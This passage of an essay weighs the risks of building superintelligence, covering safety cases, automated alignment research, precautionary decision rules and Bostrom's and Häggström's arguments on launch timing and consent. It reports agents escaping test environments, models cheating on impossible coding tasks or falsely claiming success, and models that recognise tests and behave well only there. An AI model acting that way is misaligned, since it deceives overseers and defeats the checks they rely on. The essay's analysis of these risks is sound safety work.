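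The opposite mistake is to argue that a catastrophe will happen because nobody has shown that the system is safe. This treats catastrophe as certain if the safety argument is flawed, but the strangelet argument was flawed and the Earth was fine. Assuming certainty is legitimate for a worst-case limit but not for a best estimate. In the example, it would raise the total risk from 0.5 to 5 per cent without any new evidence of danger. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this mistake to the extent that they give positive reasons to expect disaster, and their conclusion is only as strong as those reasons.

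The formula also lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues point out. Suppose an argument implies a 99 per cent chance of doom, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument is flawed. If the chance of doom is only 10 per cent when the argument is flawed, the total is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81 per cent.

They also consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to do this, and that not dropping it seems equally likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. A superintelligence is different because researchers can describe how it might cause a disaster. To estimate how likely a disaster would be if a safety argument failed, researchers would need to ask what the system would then try to do, how much power it would have,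 and which other barriers would remain.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry introduced the practice formally in 1965. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted it to advanced AI in six steps:

1. Define the whole system, including its human staff and monitors, and where the developer wants to deploy it.
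2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
4. Divide the system into smaller parts.
5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Show that the parts are also unlikely to cause one together.

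The third step makes explicit some assumptions that a developer might otherwise take for granted, and the arguments for the later steps contain others. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four types of argument. A developer can claim that the AI cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The argument from inability assumes that testers look for dangerous strategies about as well as real attackers would, and the argument from trustworthiness assumes that good behaviour will continue after the tests end. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from the first type towards the last as AI systems become more powerful, so the arguments will depend on assumptions that are harder to check.

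In September 2026, after its agents had escaped from test environments, OpenAI began to apply the idea of safety cases to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the September guidelines did not cover deployment. By November, however, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it moved from internal use to outside customers.

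Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the company's September guidelines guard against a flawed safety case. Another employee looks for gaps in it, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Any senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run. However, everyone who can stop a run works for OpenAI.

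Clymer and colleagues wanted outsiders to write the opposing document, which they called a risk case. They took the idea from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry had criticised how people used safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They mainly object that AI researchers write a safety case once the model is finished and rely on having found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely approves a finished product.

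A developer also needs to know when an old safety case no longer applies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a later proposal by OpenAI's leaders that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They would base the thresholds mainly on how well a model predicts text, and partly on other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that this measure is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Unless the other tests detected those improvements, a model could become more dangerous without triggering a new safety case.

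### Which assumption to check first

Once a safety case lists its assumptions, the formula can show which matters most. In the original example, the argument had a 5 per cent chance of resting on a false assumption. The table divides that chance among three assumptions, using invented figures and supposing for simplicity that at most one is false.

| Assumption | Chance that it is false | Chance of catastrophe if it is false | Contribution to the risk |
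|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot steal the model | 3% | 2% | 0.06% |
| The model behaves in real use as it does in tests | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |
| Staff can shut the system down in time | 1% | 4% | 0.04% |
| Total | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |

The first assumption is the most likely to be false, but the second accounts for four fifths of the risk. If a developer worked only on the first and made the model impossible to steal, the chance of catastrophe would still be 0.44 per cent.

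The best choice also depends on how good the available checks are. Suppose a security audit would find 90 per cent of the cases in which outsiders could steal the model, and the developer would then cancel the deployment. The audit would reduce the risk by 0.054 percentage points. A check on the second assumption that found only 20 per cent of false cases would reduce it by more, 0.08 points. If that check found only 10 per cent, because the model usually recognised it as another test, the security audit would be the better use of the same effort. Most of the remaining risk would then come from an assumption that nobody knew how to check reliably, and the developer could reduce it only by limiting what the model could do if the assumption were false.

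### When AI agents do the safety research

Developers hope to hand much of this checking to AI agents. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that this could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no agent tried to sabotage the work. They examine a plan in which each generation of agents researches the next and estimates the probability that it is secretly pursuing its own goal. If the estimate is reassuring, people deploy the new generation, which then helps to assess its successor.

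Some of the errors would occur in individual studies. Researchers cannot test a powerful AI by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and must judge how much these reveal. People are systematically unreliable at such judgments. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. For example, if reviewers catch 90 per cent of 50 obvious errors and 10 per cent of 50 subtle ones, 45 of the 50 remaining errors are subtle.

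Agents may also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make or look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for hidden goals as "scheming_test.py", a name that would reveal the test to the model being tested.

An assessment can also go wrong even when every study in it is correct within its stated uncertainty. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that the next system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If these chances were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten relied on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong in a way that undermined them all, the chance would be at least 10 per cent. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions, and they can produce far more papers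 than people can check for hidden connections.

Substantial evidence shows that present agents mislead people. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They predict that later ones will be harder to catch, but do not estimate how likely a disastrous assessment would be. Human researchers share assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light, until experiments and a new theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI safety researchers may not get the same chance to correct themselves, because a mistaken assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system first.

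They suggest mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, or asking agents to condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people can check closely. They also suggest having a red team hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers found 80 of 100 planted errors and 8 real ones, the red team could estimate that they had also found 80% of the real errors and missed about 2. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is least likely to be true of mistakes that no human would think to plant.

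## How to decide when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Even after every check on a safety argument, experts may disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent or 30 per cent, but someone has to decide whether to build the system. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choosing under such uncertainty, some of which do not use probabilities.

### One table and three rules

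Suppose a developer can build a superintelligence now, wait for more safety research, or never build one. Building is safe only if a particular assumption is true. The payoffs below are illustrative and include everything people gain or lose.

| Choice | If the assumption holds | If it fails | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wait | 80 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
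| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the assumption holds, waiting does less good than building now because the benefits come later, and some people die before receiving them. If it fails, researchers who wait will probably discover the problem in time, so the loss is much smaller than if they had built now.

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. If the assumption has a probability p of failing, building now is worth 100 − 1,100p on average, waiting is worth 80 − 130p, and never building is worth 0. Building now is best when p is below 20/970, or about 2 per cent. Waiting is best from there up to 80/130, or about 62 per cent, and never building is best above that.

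This rule doesn't always need a precise probability. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent would wait, as would someone who puts it at 50 per cent. Near the lower limit, however, modest doubts can change the decision. In the earlier example of model uncertainty, a 5 per cent chance of a false assumption raised the total risk to about 0.5 per cent, which would still favour building now. If that chance were 25 per cent, the total would be about 2.5 per cent, and the developer should wait.

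The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, whatever the probabilities. In the table, that option is never building. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the problem with an example in which maximin ranks an option worth 7 or 6 above one worth 15 or 5, even if the second has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 15. In the same way, maximin would rule out ever building a superintelligence even if the safety assumption had only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing.

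Minimax regret also works without probabilities, but it counts missed gains. Regret is the difference between an option's value and the value of the best option in the same circumstances. If the assumption holds, building now was best, so the regret is 20 for waiting and 100 for never building. If it fails, never building was best, so the regret is 50 for waiting and 1,000 for building now. Waiting has the smallest maximum regret, 50, so it is the choice under this rule.

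Cautious people can disagree about which of these rules to follow. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, retold in the encyclopedia, a lake seems to be dying. Adding a chemical might save it, but the lake might recover without the chemical or die even with it, and the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The worst case is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours adding it.

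### When the payoffs change

All three answers depend on the payoffs. The next table changes one feature of the original example at a time.

| Change | Highest expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Build now below 2%, wait up to 62%, never build above that | Never build | Wait |
| The catastrophe is ten times worse (−10,000) | Build now below 0.2%, wait up to 62%, never build above that | Never build | Wait |
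| The gains are a hundred times larger (10,000 and 8,000) | Build now below 68%, wait up to 99%, never build above that | Never build | Build now |
| Waiting loses 120 if the assumption fails | Build now below 2%, wait up to 40%, never build above that | Never build | Never build |
| Never building loses 60 in either case | Build now below 2%, wait above that | Wait | Wait |

Someone who expects superintelligence to extend life by centuries, as in Bostrom's timing models, might choose payoffs like those in the third row. These larger gains don't change the maximin choice, which depends only on the worst cases. The last row represents a world where a superintelligence would have prevented other disasters, such as pandemics. In that row, maximin favours waiting instead of never building, because waiting has the milder worst case.

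Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. We could, for example, add to the original table a costly programme to dismantle existing AI, with a value of −90 if the assumption holds and 60 if it fails. The programme's largest regret is 190, so the rule rejects it. But if the assumption fails, the programme raises the best available result from 0 to 60, and so raises the regret for waiting from 50 to 110. The largest regret for never building is still 100, so never building replaces waiting as the rule's choice.

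In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) defends a compromise between expected value and maximin. Her rule starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(q), where q is the probability of getting at least that much. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(q) = q<sup>2</sup>, which gives a 50 per cent chance of an improvement a weight of only 25 per cent. Building now is then worth −1,000 + 1,100(1 − p)<sup>2</sup>, and waiting is worth −50 + 130(1 − p)<sup>2</sup>. Building now is best when p is below about 1 per cent, and waiting is best from there up to about 38 per cent.

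Buchak considers a wide range of such attitudes reasonable, but not maximin, because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well. Her rule explains how two people can agree on every probability and payoff and still choose differently. It still requires probabilities, so a developer who has no idea whether p is 0.1 or 10 per cent can't tell whether to build or wait.

### The precautionary principle

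The precautionary principle says, roughly, that people should guard against a serious danger before science has established that it is real. Its versions differ in strength. The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread statement, written by a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists, says that people should take precautions and that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof.

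In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that the stronger version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Applied to AI, it would forbid building a superintelligence, because that might kill everyone, and forbid waiting, because people would die whom the superintelligence might have saved. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they concentrate on one danger at a time. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, notice dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to assume nature is harmless. He does not demand proof of harm before governments act, and agrees that it can make sense to spend a lot to prevent a small chance of disaster.

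These biases could distort judgments about AI in either direction. People who have seen many films about hostile robots may overlook the deaths that better medicine could prevent. But people may also underestimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, because deaths from cancer are much easier to imagine.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel rejects some easy replies to Sunstein. One is to ignore any danger for which the evidence falls below a fixed threshold, but this doesn't help when there is enough evidence for both the dangers of acting and the dangers of not acting. Another is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel answers that a government that regulates is also acting, so it too must avoid causing harm. This objection is weaker when a developer decides not to build something, because the developer doesn't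 force anyone else to do without it.

### Gardiner's restricted version

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner responds to such problems by limiting precaution to cases where maximin is sensible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his conditions:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities, or the available estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
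3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. All the outcomes they consider are realistic.

In the original table, these conditions might rule out building now but not waiting, because a loss of 1,000 may be unacceptable while a loss of 50 is bearable. The second condition is the hardest to apply to superintelligence, because Bostrom and others care a great deal about the possible gains. The fourth condition keeps the principle from applying to what Jeroen Hopster calls "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful". The incidents of 2026 make it easier to defend the claim that loss of control is a realistic danger, though people recovered from all of them.

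Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions cover only easy decisions. Suppose that waiting were impossible and that the gain from building were just 1 if the assumption held. Maximin and minimax regret would favour never building, and so would expected value if the chance of failure were above about 0.1 per cent. That agreement doesn't help with the original table, where the gains are large and the rules conflict. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution. In ship navigation, for example, precaution consists of many different practices.

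### Steel's proportional version

Steel instead adjusts the precaution to the danger. His principle first requires that uncertainty not be a reason for inaction when the threat is serious. Anyone applying it then has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence for it is needed, and what precaution to take.

A precaution must be consistent and efficient. It is consistent if the standard of harm and evidence used to justify it does not also forbid it. It is efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

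Suppose the proposed standard forbids any action that could possibly lead to an irreversible catastrophe. A ban on superintelligence would fail the consistency test if it could drive the work to a careless developer who then caused such a catastrophe. Regulators could instead forbid only actions for which there is credible scientific evidence of a path to catastrophe. If there were such evidence for building superintelligence but not for banning it, the ban would pass.

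The efficiency test can then rule out a ban that is stricter than necessary. In the original table, if the safety target is to avoid any loss greater than 100, both waiting and never building meet it. If the assumption holds, waiting gives up 20 of the possible gain and never building gives up all 100, so waiting is the efficient precaution. If the target were to avoid any loss greater than 20, never building would be the only option that meets it.

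Steel's version answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis, because it compares the dangers of a precaution with the dangers it is meant to prevent. But someone still has to choose the safety target, and the example shows that this choice can determine the result.

### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve the principle for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough for local harm. They reject the objection that their principle would forbid crossing a road, because a pedestrian's fatal mistake does not spread to everyone else. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops, which they think could spread uncontrollably, but not to small-scale nuclear power, whose accidents are local and well studied.

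They argue, in part, that a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin may look reasonable once, but the same reasoning would justify taking it repeatedly until ruin was almost certain. They conclude that society should treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

That conclusion is too strong for a risk people take only once, and even repeated risks need not lead to ruin if they shrink quickly enough. Society could also limit the total risk. If it accepted at most a 1 per cent chance of ruin overall, it could take about a hundred one-in-10,000 risks before having to stop.

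They also argue that ruin is permanent, so the loss is infinite. Multiplying an infinite loss by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Replacing −1,000 with minus infinity in the decision table would therefore rule out building now, however unlikely the assumption was to fail.

But other choices may also carry some chance of ruin. Suppose building a superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, while never building one leaves a 1 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic does so. Both expected losses are infinite, so comparing them cannot show that 1 per cent is better than 10. Choosing the option with the lowest total probability of ruin would fix this, but it requires the probability estimates that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

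Taleb and colleagues would resist using a new technology to reduce other dangers. They prefer to remove the source of a threat, because adding an intervention may create new risks. They say that arguing we need genetically modified crops to prevent famine is like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Critics of AI development also compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom rejects the comparison. The comparison is strongest when people have a safer way to reach the same goal, as Taleb and colleagues believe they do with hunger.

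### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a different reason for caution, one that applies even to people who are not especially risk-averse. According to the encyclopedia, they considered choices where the outcome is uncertain, more information may arrive, and at least one option is irreversible. For example, a government that leaves a rainforest standing can still clear it next year, but once it clears the forest, it can't decide to use it another way. Option value is the extra value of keeping such a choice open.

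Suppose the assumption in the original table has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Building now is then worth −10 on average. If people waited but were committed to building afterwards, they would get 80 if the assumption held and −1,000 if it failed, for an average of −28, which is worse than building now. But if they learned during the delay whether the assumption held, and abandoned the project if it failed, they would get 80 or −50, for an average of 67. Being able to act on what they learn therefore raises the average value of waiting by 95.

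The option value of waiting shrinks if people learn little. Suppose the research would detect a false assumption with probability d and never raise a false alarm. Waiting is then worth −28 + 95d, so it beats never building only if d is above about 29 per cent. If d is 10 per cent, waiting is worth −18.5, which makes it the worst of the three choices, and never building is the best. An AI that recognised tests and behaved well in them could keep d low no matter how long researchers waited.

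Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, because people who die during the delay cannot benefit from a later launch. The original table allows for this by reducing the gain from 100 to 80. With a 3 per cent chance of failure, waiting is worth about 76 and building now is worth 67. If delay instead cut the gain to 40, waiting would be worth about 37, and building now would be better. However, the survivors of a delay could still decide to build, which would be impossible after an extinction.

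### Bets that stake everything

The Kelly rule, named after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, tells gamblers how much of their money to stake on a favourable bet that they can repeat. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a gambler who bets on heads either wins an amount equal to her stake or loses it. If she stakes a fraction f of her money each time, the logarithm of her wealth changes on average by

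0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

This is highest when f is 0.2, so she should stake a fifth of her money on each bet. In the long run, she will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction.

If the gambler staked everything each time, her expected wealth after ten bets would be 6.2 times her starting money, compared with about 1.5 times under the Kelly rule. But that average comes from a 0.6 per cent chance of having 1,024 times her starting money. She has a 99.4 per cent chance of losing everything and being unable to bet again.

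Scott Alexander thinks that inventing technologies such as medicines has been a great bet for humanity, even though some inventions did harm. But a sensible gambler does not stake everything even on a great bet, and Alexander argues that people stake everything when they pursue a technology that could destroy the world.

His comparison explains why a good record with earlier technologies does not justify taking every new risk, but it doesn't prove that a single bet on superintelligence would be wrong. The Kelly rule maximises the average logarithm of wealth. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, losing everything counts as infinitely bad, as it does in the ruin argument. A gambler who valued every extra pound equally would stake everything each time. Similarly, someone who values a catastrophe at −1,000 and maximises expected value would still build now if the risk were below 2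 per cent.

Repeating a risky choice can also make it safer when the losses are small, because each loss leaves the person able to continue and the losses average out. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays ten dollars or nothing with a guaranteed four dollars. A cautious person might take the four dollars once, but over a hundred flips, the coin has about a 97 per cent chance of paying more than the 400 dollars from the safe choice.

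Under the Kelly rule, a small bet is also better than no bet when the odds are good. The rule therefore supports staged deployment as long as each stage risks only a small part of what people have. It would not support even a small trial of a superintelligence that might escape, because people could still lose everything.

### Who has to prove what

The choice of rule also affects who bears the burden of proof. Under the expected value rule, the payoffs determine what each side must prove. In the original table, a developer who wants to build now must show that the chance of failure is below about 2 per cent, and an opponent who wants a permanent ban must show that it is above 62 per cent. If neither succeeds, everyone should wait.

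Under maximin, an opponent of deployment only has to show that a catastrophe is realistic. A developer who reduced its probability from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent would be no closer to permission. Minimax regret doesn't depend on probabilities either, so the two sides must argue about the payoffs. A developer would have to show that waiting could forfeit more than 1,000, and a supporter of a permanent ban that waiting could turn out more than 100 worse than the best choice.

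Supporters of precaution usually place the burden of proof on whoever creates the danger, but they disagree about how much proof to require. Taleb and colleagues want near-certainty of safety when the potential harm is ruin. According to the encyclopedia, precaution doesn't always require absolute proof of safety, since a regulator can set a lower standard. Buchak's view also puts the burden on the risk-taker. For example, a driver whose back seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive without repairing the belts, but not to stop for repairs and arrive late.

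The arguments from option value and the Kelly rule lead to more specific requirements. Someone who asks for a delay should explain what researchers could learn from it and how that would change the decision. A developer who proposes a limited trial should show, as with any staged deployment, that people could recover from the worst failure.

The burden of proof also affects how much evidence people gather. The encyclopedia cites an argument by Alessandra Arcuri that if a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may deliberately avoid studying the dangers. She suggests sharing the burden, so that opponents would provide some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the developer would then have to supply information about the system before getting approval. A purely imaginary danger couldn't block a project, and the company that expects to profit would pay for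 further research. But the company would have a reason to find its own system safe, so a regulator would need independent experts to check the results.

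## Whose interests count and who may accept the risk

Anyone who estimates the value of launching a superintelligence, or of waiting, has to decide whose gains and losses to count. Bostrom has done this calculation twice, more than twenty years apart, counting a different group of people each time, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Ten million years of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) mainly took the impersonal view, which also counts people whose existence depends on our choices. He supposed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, with about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10<sup>23</sup> people could live there at once. Each second of delay would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

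Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters far more than speed, even though the argument seems to call for the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same, a year of delay loses a billionth of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth of the total, so it is worth a delay of ten million years.

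The figure is the delay that a one-point reduction in risk would justify, and it does not mean that anyone should wait that long. If a 50 per cent risk fell at a rate of 10 per cent a year, the best wait would be about 180 years. After that, another year of research would remove less than a one-in-a-billion risk, too little to justify the delay. The figure also depends on how long humanity could last. If the limit were 10,000 years, a one-point reduction would justify a delay of only a century.

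Counting large numbers of future people can also make expected-death calculations absurd. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) notes that with 10<sup>16</sup> future people at stake, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to ten billion expected deaths. With Bostrom's largest estimates, even a chance of one in 10<sup>30</sup> amounts to trillions, and Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. He has some sympathy for counting future people but now considers it an impractical detour, because the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

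### One rule, two death rates

Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Binder's simple model of deployment risk weighs these against the danger of launching too early. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk.

Suppose humanity has a yearly chance m of dying out from causes other than AI, and a launch would succeed with probability A. The chance that humanity survives for t years and then launches successfully is e<sup>−mt</sup> × A. Waiting another year reduces the first factor by a proportion of about m, so it is worthwhile only if A grows by a larger proportion. If m is 0.1 per cent and a year of research would raise the chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent, people should wait, because that is a proportional gain of 1.1 per cent. They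 should launch if the research would raise the chance only from 99 to 99.05 per cent, a proportional gain of about 0.05 per cent.

If the risk of catastrophe falls at a constant rate k, the rule is to launch when the risk reaches m/(m + k). If m is 0.1 per cent and k is 10 per cent, that threshold is about 1 per cent, and a risk that starts at 50 per cent takes about 39 years to reach it. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best time to launch in Bostrom's person-affecting model is after nine and a half years, when the risk is 19 per cent.

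The two formulas are almost the same, but they use different death rates. Binder's m is the yearly chance that humanity dies out. Bostrom uses the yearly chance that an individual dies, which he sets at 2.5 per cent, 25 times the figure in the example. If humanity faced a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of extinction, Binder's rule would recommend launching at a 20 per cent risk.

Which death rate to use depends on whether future people count. On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths during a delay are a loss, but later generations still follow, and their lives account for nearly all of what is at stake. On the person-affecting view, those later lives do not compensate for the deaths during the delay.

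On a person-affecting view, there is a strong reason to hurry only if people already alive might live very long lives. Bostrom observed in 2003 that without that possibility, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. Preventing it would still be very important on this view, but roughly comparable to fighting poverty and disease.

The impersonal view can also support launching immediately. Under Binder's rule, if safety research made no progress, we should launch at once even at a 99 per cent risk, because a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway. This assumes that only a superintelligence can end the background risk. If better public health and diplomacy halved the 0.1 per cent risk every fifty years, the total chance of extinction from other causes would be only about 7 per cent. People who thought a future without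 superintelligence would be just as good should then refuse any launch riskier than that.

### The old and the young

Bostrom uses an average of 40 remaining years, but people differ widely in how long they have left. An 80-year-old may not live to see a launch ten years from now, while a 20-year-old almost certainly will. Bostrom acknowledges that the best launch date therefore differs from person to person.

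His timing rule can be applied to each person separately. The table again assumes a 50 per cent starting risk that falls at 10 per cent a year, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success. The death rates for the first and last people are illustrative.

| Person | Yearly chance of dying during the wait | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old person with ten years left | 10% | About four weeks | 50% |
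| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 9.5 years | 19% |
| A healthy 20-year-old | 0.07%, rising to 0.4% by the age of 50 | About 29 years | About 3% |

At first, the 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting, because her chance of dying is already as low as it would be after a successful launch. An immediate launch, which is nearly ideal for the old person, would give her a 50% chance of dying at 20.

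Poor and sick people also have more reason to accept the risk, because they have less to lose and more to gain. If a launch added only 20 years of life, someone whose life also became ten times as good would break even at a 93 per cent risk of death, compared with 67 per cent for someone whose life became twice as good.

Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom says this only narrows the gap in average remaining years between rich and poor countries, so people in poor countries still have less time to wait on average. A more serious difficulty is that the poor gain only if the benefits reach them. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but he sets the question aside. If new medicines took twenty years to reach a poor village, many of the people with the strongest apparent reason to hurry would bear the full risk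 of a launch and die before the medicines arrived.

### Extra weight for the worst-off

Many moral philosophers hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view, called prioritarianism, favours an earlier launch than his main models do, because benefits to the old, the sick and the poor would count for more. He doesn't say how much earlier.

A simple example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Half the population has ten years left on average and half has sixty, with a constant death rate in each group. On the table's assumptions, waiting four years maximises total life expectancy, at a risk of 34 per cent. If the older group's years count double, the best wait falls to about two years and the risk rises to 40 per cent. If the younger group's years count double, the wait rises to nearly seven years and the risk falls to 25 per cent.

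The result therefore depends on which group is worse off, and Bostrom considers several answers. The old deserve extra weight if being badly off means having few years left, and the young do if it means having lived only a few years. He rejects the second answer with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without treatment, and the only dose would let either of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived less.

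On another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond seventy adds little. Accepting this view would delay the launch considerably, because success would be worth less and the young would have the most to lose. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but patients so reluctant to give up more than a month may also be reluctant to risk all the time they have left.

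People also care about one another. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandson's sake, and he might prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

### Asking the passengers

All these calculations are ways of choosing a date on people's behalf, and Häggström asks who has the right to make that choice. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, he imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. The passenger would refuse. Häggström remarks that the driver at least asked, whereas the head of OpenAI has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

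In such cases, medicine has a settled rule that a doctor needs the patient's informed consent. Häggström concedes that this rule fits large engineering projects badly. Giving everyone on Earth a veto would let one person stop any project that affected everybody. Without a veto, some people would bear a risk they had refused, which Sven Ove Hansson would not call informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he proposes that, at a minimum, a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.

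Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and that Bostrom's calculations omit much of what people want. For instance, Häggström cares about future generations, and the models leave out that preference. A defender could answer that people misunderstand their own interests and would want an early launch if they thought it through. Häggström does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects paternalism that would take a 95 per cent risk of killing everyone to give people longer lives.

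Bostrom has answered similar criticisms from readers online. He says an analyst can work out the trade-offs without saying who should decide, much as one can study an operation's risks to help a patient choose. He accepts that a wish for the world not to end belongs in a fuller analysis, which he has left for later. He also argues that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future, so the person-affecting view is closer to ordinary politics than the impersonal one.

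These answers are a reasonable defence of the calculations, which come out the same whoever makes the decision. They do not show that anyone is entitled to act on the results. Raising average life expectancy would be a reason for people to vote for a launch, but it would not justify going ahead without asking them.

### Testing the consent rule

A majority vote and a calculation of average benefit can set very different limits on risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Aaronson's own is 2 per cent. Suppose five people have Faust parameters of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 2 and 20 per cent. A bare majority would accept a risk of up to 0.1 per cent, and four of the five would accept up to 0.01 per cent. A unanimity rule would allow no risk, because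 one person accepts none. A planner who averaged the five figures would allow 4.4 per cent, which four of the five would reject.

Voters who consent to one launch have also not consented to a series of them. Häggström warns that a company might treat a 2 per cent risk of extinction as acceptable for its next model, and then again for the one after that. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. Voters would therefore need to approve a limit on the total risk across all releases.

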